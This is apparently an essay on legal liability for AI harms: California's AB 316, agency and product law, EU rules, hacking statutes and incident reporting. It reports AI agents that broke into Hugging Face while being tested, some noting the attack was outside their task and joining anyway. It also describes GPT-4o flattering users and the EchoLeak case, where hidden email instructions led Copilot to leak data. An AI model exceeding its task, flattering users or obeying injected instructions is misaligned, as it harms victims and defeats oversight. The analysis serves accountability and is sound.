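### The defence that California has barred

California has written a similar conclusion into a statute. Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

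The rule covers everyone in the chain. If a rejected applicant sued over the hiring model, neither the software firm that trained it nor the bank that relied on it could argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own. The definition of artificial intelligence is also broad, covering any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings.

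The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The section expressly allows any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, as well as evidence that another person or entity was also at fault. According to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it would still permit.

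Under AB 316, the manufacturer of Matthias's galloping robot dog could not argue in a California court that it wasn't liable because the dog had taught itself to gallop. It could still argue that no reasonable manufacturer would have foreseen a dangerous gait, or that the parents had ignored a warning. These arguments might be correct, and the court can test them. The law therefore bars the crudest form of agency laundering, but a company that faces a real responsibility gap can still say so.

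AB 316 also leaves room for blame to move to the wrong person. A rule like it would not prevent a company from arguing, as OpenAI did, that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT, because that argument was about causation and his own conduct. AB 316 also doesn't specify who should take the share of fault that jurors might otherwise have given the machine. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, that share often went to the victim or the user.

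AB 316 does not create a new right to sue. A claimant still has to establish a case under an existing rule, such as California's general principle that people are liable for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) describes AB 316 as a rule for civil defendants, so it does not apply to criminal trials.

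### Employers and manufacturers

Lawyers who want to hold a company liable for an AI system mostly borrow from two older models. An employer answers for what an employee does at work, and a manufacturer answers for a defective product. A claimant can also rely on ordinary negligence, which concerns the company's own carelessness. In outline, the three work like this:

| Basis | What the claimant has to prove | How the company can reply |
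|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused a recognised injury | It took reasonable care, or could not have foreseen this kind of harm |
| Employer's liability | An employee wronged the claimant while doing the job | The employee did nothing wrong, or was acting outside the job |
| Product liability | The product had a defect or inadequate warnings, and this caused the injury | The product was reasonably safe, or something else caused the injury |

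None of these requires a court to treat the AI as a person. Aaron Rieke, a former US Federal Trade Commission official, told a panel in Washington in October 2026, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (reported in Keith 2026, *Panel*).

The employer model helps victims because they do not have to show that the employer itself did anything wrong. In the earlier example, a sales manager tells an AI agent to maximise revenue, and it misleads elderly customers about insurance. If a human salesman had done this at work, the company would normally have to compensate the customers, whatever the manager had told him or expected him to do. Applying the same rule to the AI agent would make the manager's vague instruction much less useful as an excuse.

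But employer liability requires an employee who has done something wrong, and the law does not regard software as capable of wrongdoing. A court could instead ask whether a person who gave the customers the same advice would have been careless and, if so, hold the company liable. The company's liability would then depend on the AI's conduct, without the AI having to be a party to the case.

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the American rules, classes a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The law firm thinks this is bad for companies because an employer can sometimes avoid paying for harm an employee caused by showing that the employee was on a "frolic", acting for his own purposes rather than the employer's, but that defense isn't available when the harm was done with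 a tool.

That is correct, but calling the agent an instrument also helps companies, even though it takes away one of their excuses. The owner of a tool is not automatically liable for everything that goes wrong with it, so the insurance customers might have to prove that the company had been careless, as Moffatt did.

Sometimes the "agent" is the firm that supplied the AI. Dickinson Wright cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job applicant argues that a company selling AI hiring software acts as the employer's agent and can be liable for discrimination. A Californian federal court has allowed this claim to go ahead. If the argument succeeds, the applicant in the hiring example could sue the firm that chose ten years of old hiring decisions as training data, as well as the bank that used the resulting system.

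The product model fits developers better than deployers because it focuses on how the system was made. A claimant could argue that a learned disposition is itself the defect, for instance that a coding agent was unsafe because its training had rewarded it for getting around obstacles. People who regard the system as a mere tool tend not to ask whether its dispositions are defective, but the law that governs tools would require them to. The claimant would still have to prove that the disposition caused her injury and, in many American states, that a safer design was available. Both might be very difficult to prove without access to the training records.

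U.S. law is also unsettled on whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed in 2025, without deciding whether they were right. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* describes the AI LEAD Act, a proposal that would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products. Claimants could then sue developers over design flaws or missing warnings. Deployers could be liable if they substantially modified or intentionally misused the system.

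### Agency law as a list of problems

Because companies now sell "AI agents", some legal scholars want the law to treat the software much as it treats a human agent. In agency law, one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on her behalf and under her control, with the power to change her legal position. For example, a representative who signs a contract for a house buyer can bind the buyer to it.

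Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reject the direct comparison between software and human agents. Agency law influences people through incentives and penalties, and they think it makes little sense to manage software that way. Schmitz and Bryson made much the same point about civil servants. Desai and Riedl also worry that treating software as a human representative helps people who want to argue that it is conscious.

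Desai and Riedl propose using agency law as a list of the harms that engineers should prevent. One is an agent exceeding its authority. To prevent this, they rely on application programming interfaces, or APIs, the fixed sets of requests that one program accepts from another. An agent that books flights through an airline's API can do only what the airline has chosen to allow. Another harm is disloyalty. A travel agent who secretly steered clients to hotels that paid her, for example, would have a conflict of interest. They argue that computer scientists have neglected this kind of duty, and they want developers to include it in alignment training. They also want agents to explain themselves in ways that let users prevent or correct mistakes.

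These precautions are sensible, and they avoid any debate about whether the software is an agent in the legal sense. But an interface limits only an agent that goes through it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face looked for gaps instead. When the precautions fail, somebody still has to decide which company pays.

### The European rules

The European Union has extended the product model to software. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software, including AI systems, as a product, even when it runs on the supplier's own servers. Member states have to write the directive into their national laws, and it applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

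A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless. In deciding whether a product was defective, a court has to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. The maker of the robot dog therefore could not treat the dog's learning as separate from the toy it sold.

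The directive also helps claimants who cannot see how a company trained its model. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

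A manufacturer can generally escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defence in some circumstances. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. This resembles the test for telling a real responsibility gap from a pretended one, because a company gains nothing by not looking for defects. The legal rule is stricter in one respect, since a company that tested its product as much as could reasonably be expected would still have to pay if more advanced research could have revealed the danger.

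But the directive would not have helped most of those harmed in the cases so far. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Purely financial losses and discrimination are not enough on their own. Hugging Face is a company, Moffatt had paid too much for a ticket, and the applicant had lost a chance at a job, so all of them would have to rely on other laws.

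### Crimes that require intent

Claiming that "the AI did it" helps a company most in criminal law, because a serious crime usually requires a guilty state of mind. This became a practical question in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 40-year-old American law that prosecutors use against hackers, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation.

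Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, doubts that the companies' conduct meets this standard. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*, he points out that nothing indicates the companies told their agents to enter anyone else's network. He thinks that even if an agent in some sense intended to break in, its intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies."

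During the intrusion at Hugging Face, some agents produced text recognising that the attack was outside their task, and then joined it. If an employee had written that, prosecutors would have had strong evidence that he knew what he was doing. But a program cannot be a defendant, and nobody read the transcripts containing this text in time. OpenAI did not discover until a week later that its agents were likely responsible.

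Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised the same problem at a Senate hearing on 30 September. According to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), he said that existing law struggles with computer crimes that no human intended and does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks or exploits their most advanced models.

Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, seemed to accept this limit when he told Congress that the bureau would concentrate on people who had created such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that it would be wrong to punish someone who had lawfully created a model that a criminal then altered and spread. That second point is fair, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI's research model, which no criminal had altered and whose own training had rewarded it for looking for ways out.

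Michael Zweiback, who used to head a cybercrime section in the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, sees more room for prosecution. He told the newspaper that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so proving it would not require showing that anyone wanted a break-in. But the computer-fraud statute's offence of recklessly causing damage applies only to someone who intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, so prosecutors would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

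Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. The comparison works well for civil liability, since the common law has long made people who keep dangerous wild animals pay for injuries without proof of fault. It is less useful for a charge of hacking, because leaving a cage unlocked is not the same as intending an attack.

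Intent is much easier to prove when an agent does what its makers designed it to do. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent that acted inside customers' Amazon accounts. Perplexity had built the agent to do this, and the customers had asked for it. The dispute was over whether a customer's permission was enough or the agent also needed Amazon's. As far as intent is concerned, a company whose agent works as designed is therefore easier to charge than one whose agent unexpectedly breaks into a system, even though the second may have done far more damage.

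The federal statute also lets victims who have lost at least $5,000 sue for damages themselves, though the intent requirement is an obstacle there too. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. The nonprofit argues, as quoted by Dickinson Wright, that the company cannot escape the consequences "just by claiming that 'an AI did it.'"

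OpenAI's reported defence is more substantial than that. The company reportedly cites the technical report it published, its decision to slow development, and a model it held back for not meeting its safety standards. This is partly an account of the company's own conduct, as a defence should be. But most of these steps came after the attack, so they are weak evidence that the company took enough care beforehand.

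### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The day after the Senate hearing, Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Chris Murphy of Connecticut announced a bill to close the gap. According to Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill is meant to ensure that operators and developers of AI agents "are held liable for hacking incidents."

MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would make operators liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack but did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing such offences.

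The different standards for developers and operators make sense. In Quiggin's example, a person who asks a chatbot for medicine statistics has no idea that it might attack a government website, so she would not be knowingly running a reckless agent. The developer has much more opportunity to discover that risk, so "had reason to know" is a fair standard for developers.

OpenAI would have had trouble denying that it knew what its agents could do, since they escaped while it was measuring their ability to hack. Any case would probably have depended on whether its safeguards were reasonable. A court would then have had to look at how OpenAI set up the test and responded to the early alerts, which it could have done without deciding whether the agents had intentions.

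The wording for operators is more awkward because MeriTalk describes the agent as acting recklessly, which might require a court to find a state of mind in a computer program. Hawley put it better in an earlier op-ed, where he wrote that users should be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). The recklessness is then the user's, and a court can look for it in the usual way.

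The bill is also narrower than some of the rhetoric around it. At the hearing, Hawley said that anyone who makes a faulty product that harms people has to pay for it (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). But under the terms MeriTalk describes, a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable, however much damage its agent did.

Congress has not passed the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced it, while Hawley's own release says only that they had announced it. Dickinson Wright, writing on 9 November, was still discussing what would happen if it passed. (It is easy to confuse with Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports he introduced on 21 July. The "Agent" in that title comes from the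 initials of a longer name about access and nondiscriminatory transfer.)

### Objections to stricter liability

Hawley's main opponents on this issue are in his own party. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that his call for new rules put him at odds with much of the party and with the White House. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, argues that heavy penalties would discourage AI development while the United States is competing with China. It compares the bill to making car manufacturers pay when a robber escapes in one of their cars.

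The comparison is reasonable for ordinary misuse. If a criminal has to defeat good safeguards to make an agent rob a bank's customers, he is the obvious person to blame. But there was no such criminal in the Hugging Face case. A closer comparison is a car that drove itself through a shop window while its manufacturer was testing it, and few people would object to making the manufacturer pay for the window.

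The worry that liability will hinder development is harder to dismiss. Liability makes risky products more expensive, which is partly its purpose, but a company may also abandon a useful product because it cannot predict which safeguards a court will later consider reasonable. Large developers can cope with that uncertainty more easily than small ones. Clearer standards for testing and isolation would help, as would limiting the harshest penalties to companies that ignored a danger they had seen.

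Open models raise a different difficulty because anyone can download them, alter them and run them on their own hardware. Suppose one company trains a model, a stranger removes its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, a third party connects it to hacking tools, and a small business runs the result without knowing its history. If the original safeguards count as reasonable even though anyone can remove them, a victim may have to seek compensation from an anonymous stranger. If they don't, releasing an open model could become too legally risky for any company with substantial assets.

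Under the European directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. Free open-source software is exempt when developers supply it outside commercial activity. The AI LEAD Act would also make deployers liable for substantial changes. These rules work if someone can identify the change that caused the harm. They are less useful if a later change exposed a disposition already in the original model, because the original developer and whoever made the change could then plausibly blame each other.

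The last objection is that strict liability makes people pay when they are not at fault. In civil law this seems acceptable, at least for companies that profit from the product. Making the careful toy manufacturer compensate an injured child does not imply that the manufacturer behaved badly, and the company is better placed than the parents to bear the cost or insure against it. The panel that Keith reported on also discussed compulsory insurance for AI catastrophes, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States.

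Murphy said that his bill would force the heads of large AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison "for the damage done by their products". Damage alone should not be enough to imprison someone, for the same reason that General Yamashita's execution was troubling. The bill's standard for developers does require more than damage, but "had reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" are close to the language of ordinary negligence, which Danaher thought insufficient for punishment. Congress could keep that standard for civil claims and require recklessness before anyone goes to prison.

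Strict liability may also encourage a company to settle quickly and keep its training records private, if a family can get compensation without showing how the harm arose. Other people using the same model would then not learn what was wrong with it. Even before any lawsuit, fear of liability could discourage companies from publishing detailed reports like the one OpenAI published about Hugging Face. A duty to report serious incidents, of the kind Ohm noted is missing, would make it harder for companies to withhold information in either case.

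## Which misattribution does more harm

The mere-tool view makes it more likely that a company will pay for a harm without finding out what caused it. For example, a company may settle a lawsuit quickly and never learn the cause, so its other customers go on using the same model. Agency laundering makes it more likely that a company will know exactly what caused a harm but never explain itself to the people who were hurt. None of the writers discussed so far compares the two mistakes directly, but several give reasons to think that one of them is especially damaging.

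### Why laundering might be worse

Rubel and colleagues argue that laundering is a distinct wrong because it undermines other people's ability to demand reasons. Victims of most wrongs can complain, but a rejected applicant who believes that an objective system assessed her sees nothing to complain about. The bank then never has to look at its shortlists, and nobody discovers that the model ranks people low for gaps in their work history. So laundering can hide a model's learned disposition as effectively as the mere-tool view does.

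The victim may also lose money. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that under the American rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1 per cent at fault recovers nothing. Under comparative negligence, she would still recover $99,000 of a $100,000 loss. Where contributory negligence applies, jurors who shift a few percentage points of blame from the machine to a victim they had thought faultless could deprive her of all compensation.

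Organisations gain from agency laundering. According to Rubel and colleagues, Facebook saved the cost of human reviewers, earned money from the advertisements, and could point to its algorithms when reporters complained. Someone honestly mistaken about a cause usually has a reason to correct the mistake, but a company that profits from other people's misunderstanding does not. Bryson's warning about moral hazard relies on similar reasoning.

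Companies seem to answer for harm only rarely. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses drawn mostly from the news. In almost 45 per cent of them, the same organisation had developed and deployed the system, so it was clear whom to ask. Yet these cases made up only 33 per cent of the 48 cases with any recorded response. With so few responses, that gap could be chance, and the database mostly reflects what English-language media cover. More tellingly, of 163 reports that the editors tagged as responses, only five were official statements that a developer or deployer volunteered. In these, the companies said they intended to learn but did not explain what they had learned.

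Companies that commented to journalists or regulators often blamed a user or another firm. After a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. This statement combines both misattributions by treating the model as a tool that the hospital had failed to adjust and obscuring the developer's part.

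### Why the mere-tool error might be worse

The opposite ranking, on which the "mere tool" view does more harm, starts from Chan and colleagues' argument that people who rule out machine agency cannot tell when they are giving up their own agency. If the company looks for the source of a harm only in its users, it will fix the wrong thing, and the harm will recur wherever the model runs.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, add that problems in how a developer trains or sets up an agent can cause "entire classes of incidents". One of their examples is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had combined to cause the flattery. An investigation that looked only for misuse by users would have missed this possible cause.

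Even Schmitz and Bryson, who want AI systems to have no moral status, worry about government offices that rely on a single system. Officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, question instructions and sometimes report wrongdoing. If an office replaces many of them with one system, it loses some of this variety and has fewer people to notice the system's mistakes.

The error also becomes more harmful as systems do more without instructions. An investigator who ignores a system's tendencies will miss little if the system is a search engine, but will miss most of what shaped the result if it compiled a whole literature review. Chan and colleagues note strong economic and military incentives to build more agentic systems.

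Poor records can hide the pattern even from people who are looking for it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says it is still an open question how to count a failure that recurs across separate deployments of one model. If ten employers using the same model each blame its failure on a careless recruiter, their records will show ten small problems rather than one large problem with the model.

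Someone who thinks laundering is worse could reply that paying for accidents tends to lead a company to correct a bad diagnosis. If it keeps retraining its users and its accident bills do not fall, it will eventually look for another cause. A company that knows the cause but does not pay has no similar reason to start paying. This argument seems right when harms are frequent and the company that pays can inspect the model. It is much less convincing when the harm is rare and enormous, so that nobody gets a second chance to find the cause, or when the company that pays is a customer who cannot find out how the model was trained.

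### A model of one precaution

We can compare the two mistakes using the economics of accidents. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) considers an injurer who chooses how much to spend on care. If he always has to pay for the harm he causes, he has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

The model below is this reference's own illustration, based on that idea. A company takes a precaution if

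C < s × q × D

Here C is the cost of the precaution and D is the harm it would avert. Of that harm, s is the share the company expects to pay for, and q is the share it recognises in its diagnosis. Laundering lowers s, because fewer victims succeed in holding the company accountable. The mere-tool error lowers q, because the company attributes some of the harm to its users and doesn't see that the precaution would have prevented it.

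Suppose the software firm could retrain its hiring model for $400,000 and avert $1,000,000 of harm:

| s | q | What the precaution is worth to the firm | Does it retrain the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 1 | $600,000 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.6 | $600,000 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | $360,000 | No |

In every row, retraining prevents more harm than it costs. Either mistake alone leaves the firm with enough reason to retrain, but both together do not. Excuses like the sepsis developer's are therefore particularly harmful because they can lower both numbers at once.

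Because s and q enter the formula in the same way, the formula does not favour either ranking in general, but it suggests correcting whichever mistake has produced the lower number. If s is 0.9 and q is 0.4, the precaution is worth $360,000 to the firm. Making the firm pay for all the harm (s = 1) would increase that value to only $400,000, which still does not exceed the cost of retraining the model. Raising q to 0.5 instead would increase it to $450,000, and the firm would retrain the model.

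It also matters who decides whether to retrain the model. Suppose the $1,000,000 of harm is spread evenly over ten banks that use it. A bank that had to pay for all the harm in its own hiring would have only $100,000 at stake, so it would not spend $400,000 on retraining even if it understood the problem and had access to the model. The firm that sold the model to all ten would spend the money if it had to pay for the full $1,000,000 of harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on Shavell's work, warns that when several parties could each reduce a harm, any party with nothing to lose will invest too little. In its example, a human supervisor faces liability for approving the last step, while the designer of the faulty component does not.

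Courts could compensate for a low s by raising damages. Shavell explains that if injurers sometimes escape liability, dividing the damages by the probability of being held liable restores their incentive. With s at 0.6, the firm would pay about $1.67 for each dollar of harm, and in the last row of the table retraining would again be worth $600,000 to it. But higher damages also encourage a firm to spend more on whatever repairs it believes in, including useless courses for recruiters. And if the firm does not recognise the disposition, q is zero, and it will not retrain the model however high the damages are.

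### What the model leaves out

The formula treats s and q as independent, but talk of a system's autonomy can raise q and lower s. Suppose s is 0.9 and q is 0.5. Retraining is then worth $450,000 to the firm. Its engineers discover the learned disposition, which raises q to 0.9. Its lawyers use the discovery to argue that nobody could have predicted what the model would do, which lowers s to 0.4. Retraining is now worth $360,000, and the firm leaves the model alone even though it now understands the problem much better.

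The lawyers' argument might well work. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out, it can be hard to prove a developer negligent when an agent's actions are hard to predict. But evidence about the system can also count against the developer. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats a system's safeguards and the constraints on its training as evidence of whether its developer took reasonable care. It compares a developer who ignores discoverable warning signs with a tugboat operator who failed to acquire the means of learning about a danger, and considers the developer's position arguably weaker. Discovering a disposition may therefore help a company excuse the first accident, but it will make later accidents harder to excuse.

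Companies also have reasons besides lawsuits to take care. A regulator can require precautions, and customers can leave. Shavell notes that if customers knew a product's risks perfectly, they would pay less for a dangerous one, which would give its maker sufficient incentive to take care without any liability. Similar pressure from customers may explain why Replit responded so quickly to Lemkin. Such pressure offers little protection to people who never bought anything, such as the women in Grok's images.

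The formula's most important omission is that redress matters even if it prevents nothing. Shavell thinks liability must be justified largely by the incentives it creates, because insurance can compensate victims far more cheaply. By several estimates he cites, the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar a victim receives. That is a good argument about money, but a rejected applicant who gets a cheque from an insurer still doesn't learn why the bank turned her down. If Smith and Oshana are right that responsible people owe others their reasons, agency laundering wrongs her whether or not it changes anyone's precautions, and the formula understates the harm laundering does.

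Agency laundering therefore seems worse where harms are frequent, the company could find the cause if it wanted to, and the victims have little power to hold it accountable. The mere-tool error seems worse where many customers run copies of one model or a single failure could be catastrophic, because holding someone responsible for one accident may do little to prevent the next.

### Separating the cause from the duty to answer

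Both mistakes may be avoidable if we ask separately how the system contributed to the harm and who is accountable for it. An incident report would describe the system's part in causing the harm, while a person or company would be held accountable. Chan and colleagues already make this distinction.

The usual precedent is aviation. *Beyond Training* (2026) supports Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to improve the European Union's reporting of AI incidents by separating reports from liability and setting up independent investigators. It warns that without investigators who are separate from operators and regulators, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) makes a similar recommendation and adds anonymous, no-fault reporting, on the grounds that people disclose more when they do not expect punishment. *Unsafe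 at any AUC* (2026) describes organisations with a strong safety culture as investigating failures to improve the system rather than relying mainly on individual blame.

Nuclear law often settles in advance who will pay for an accident. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) explains that the law channels liability to the plant's operator, often with a limit on the amount and a requirement for insurance or a government indemnity. Separate systems exist for learning from incidents, so an investigator can report that a valve was badly designed without affecting who compensates the neighbours.

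Copying this arrangement for AI would be awkward. A developer whose training had caused the harm would face no liability if the law channelled it all to deployers, and a bank would have less reason to check its shortlists if the law channelled it all to developers. A better rule would probably give victims one company to claim from and let that company use the investigators' findings to recover part of the cost from the others.

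### When the separation fails

California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI autonomously caused the harm, but they can still use a report about the AI's behaviour to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. If courts treat "the model did something surprising" as a complete answer, an account of what the AI did will excuse the company. To avoid this, courts would also have to ask what the company could have found out and why it accepted the risk.

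It also fails if no-fault reporting protects companies as well as their employees. An engineer is more likely to report her own mistake if nobody will punish her. But if her employer gets the same protection, it can describe its system in great detail and still refuse to explain itself to the victims, which would still be agency laundering.

If victims may use the reports in court, the company's lawyers will review every sentence before anyone outside sees it, but if they may not, victims have to prove the cause again without access to the training records. One compromise would be to keep employees' confidential statements out of court and let victims use the logs and technical facts. Even then, someone other than the developer should write the report, since Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

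The company held responsible may also be unable to pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) raises this problem for AI legal advice, which often comes from young companies that have limited funds and limit their liability by contract. A start-up with $300,000 in assets can pay at most $300,000 towards a $1,000,000 harm, so it has no financial reason to spend $400,000 on preventing that harm, however well it has diagnosed the problem. Such a company also has no reason to insure itself against debts it will never pay, which is why *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the law would have to make insurance compulsory.

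### What an incident report would have to contain

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an incident into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as the tools an agent can use) and cognitive errors (the agent's failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly). They stress that "cognitive error" is a category for analysing behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind. An investigator can therefore write that an agent misunderstood a request without blaming the agent.

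They apply these categories to EchoLeak, a weakness in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that outside researchers reported to the company. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. The public advisories did not show whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. These faults might well need different repairs. To determine which one occurred, investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning text, and a record of changes to Copilot's defences.

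According to Ezell and colleagues, a report should identify the exact version of the model and the surrounding system, the agent's tools, and what those tools allowed it to do. It should include as much of the activity log as privacy permits. Developers should also keep complete logs, information about training, and a record of changes to each version, so that investigators can ask for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, so evidence of a slow-moving harm such as biased hiring could disappear before anyone noticed the harm.

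Sidhu and colleagues propose a form in which the reporter describes what the system observably did, without explaining the cause. In a later part, the reporter can select several suspected contributing factors, including the data, the model, the user's behaviour and gaps in governance. With this form, a bank that blamed its recruiter would still have to consider the model.

The report should also name the company that will explain the harm to the victims, so that the duty to answer for it isn't overlooked. It should list the company's decisions, such as what it tested, what it let the system access, and who approved the release. It should also state how many other customers use the same version, since they may need the repair too.

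But the law does not yet require reports of many serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident", normally within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the definition covers loss of control over a model only when it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was physically hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, so that clause would not have required OpenAI to report it.
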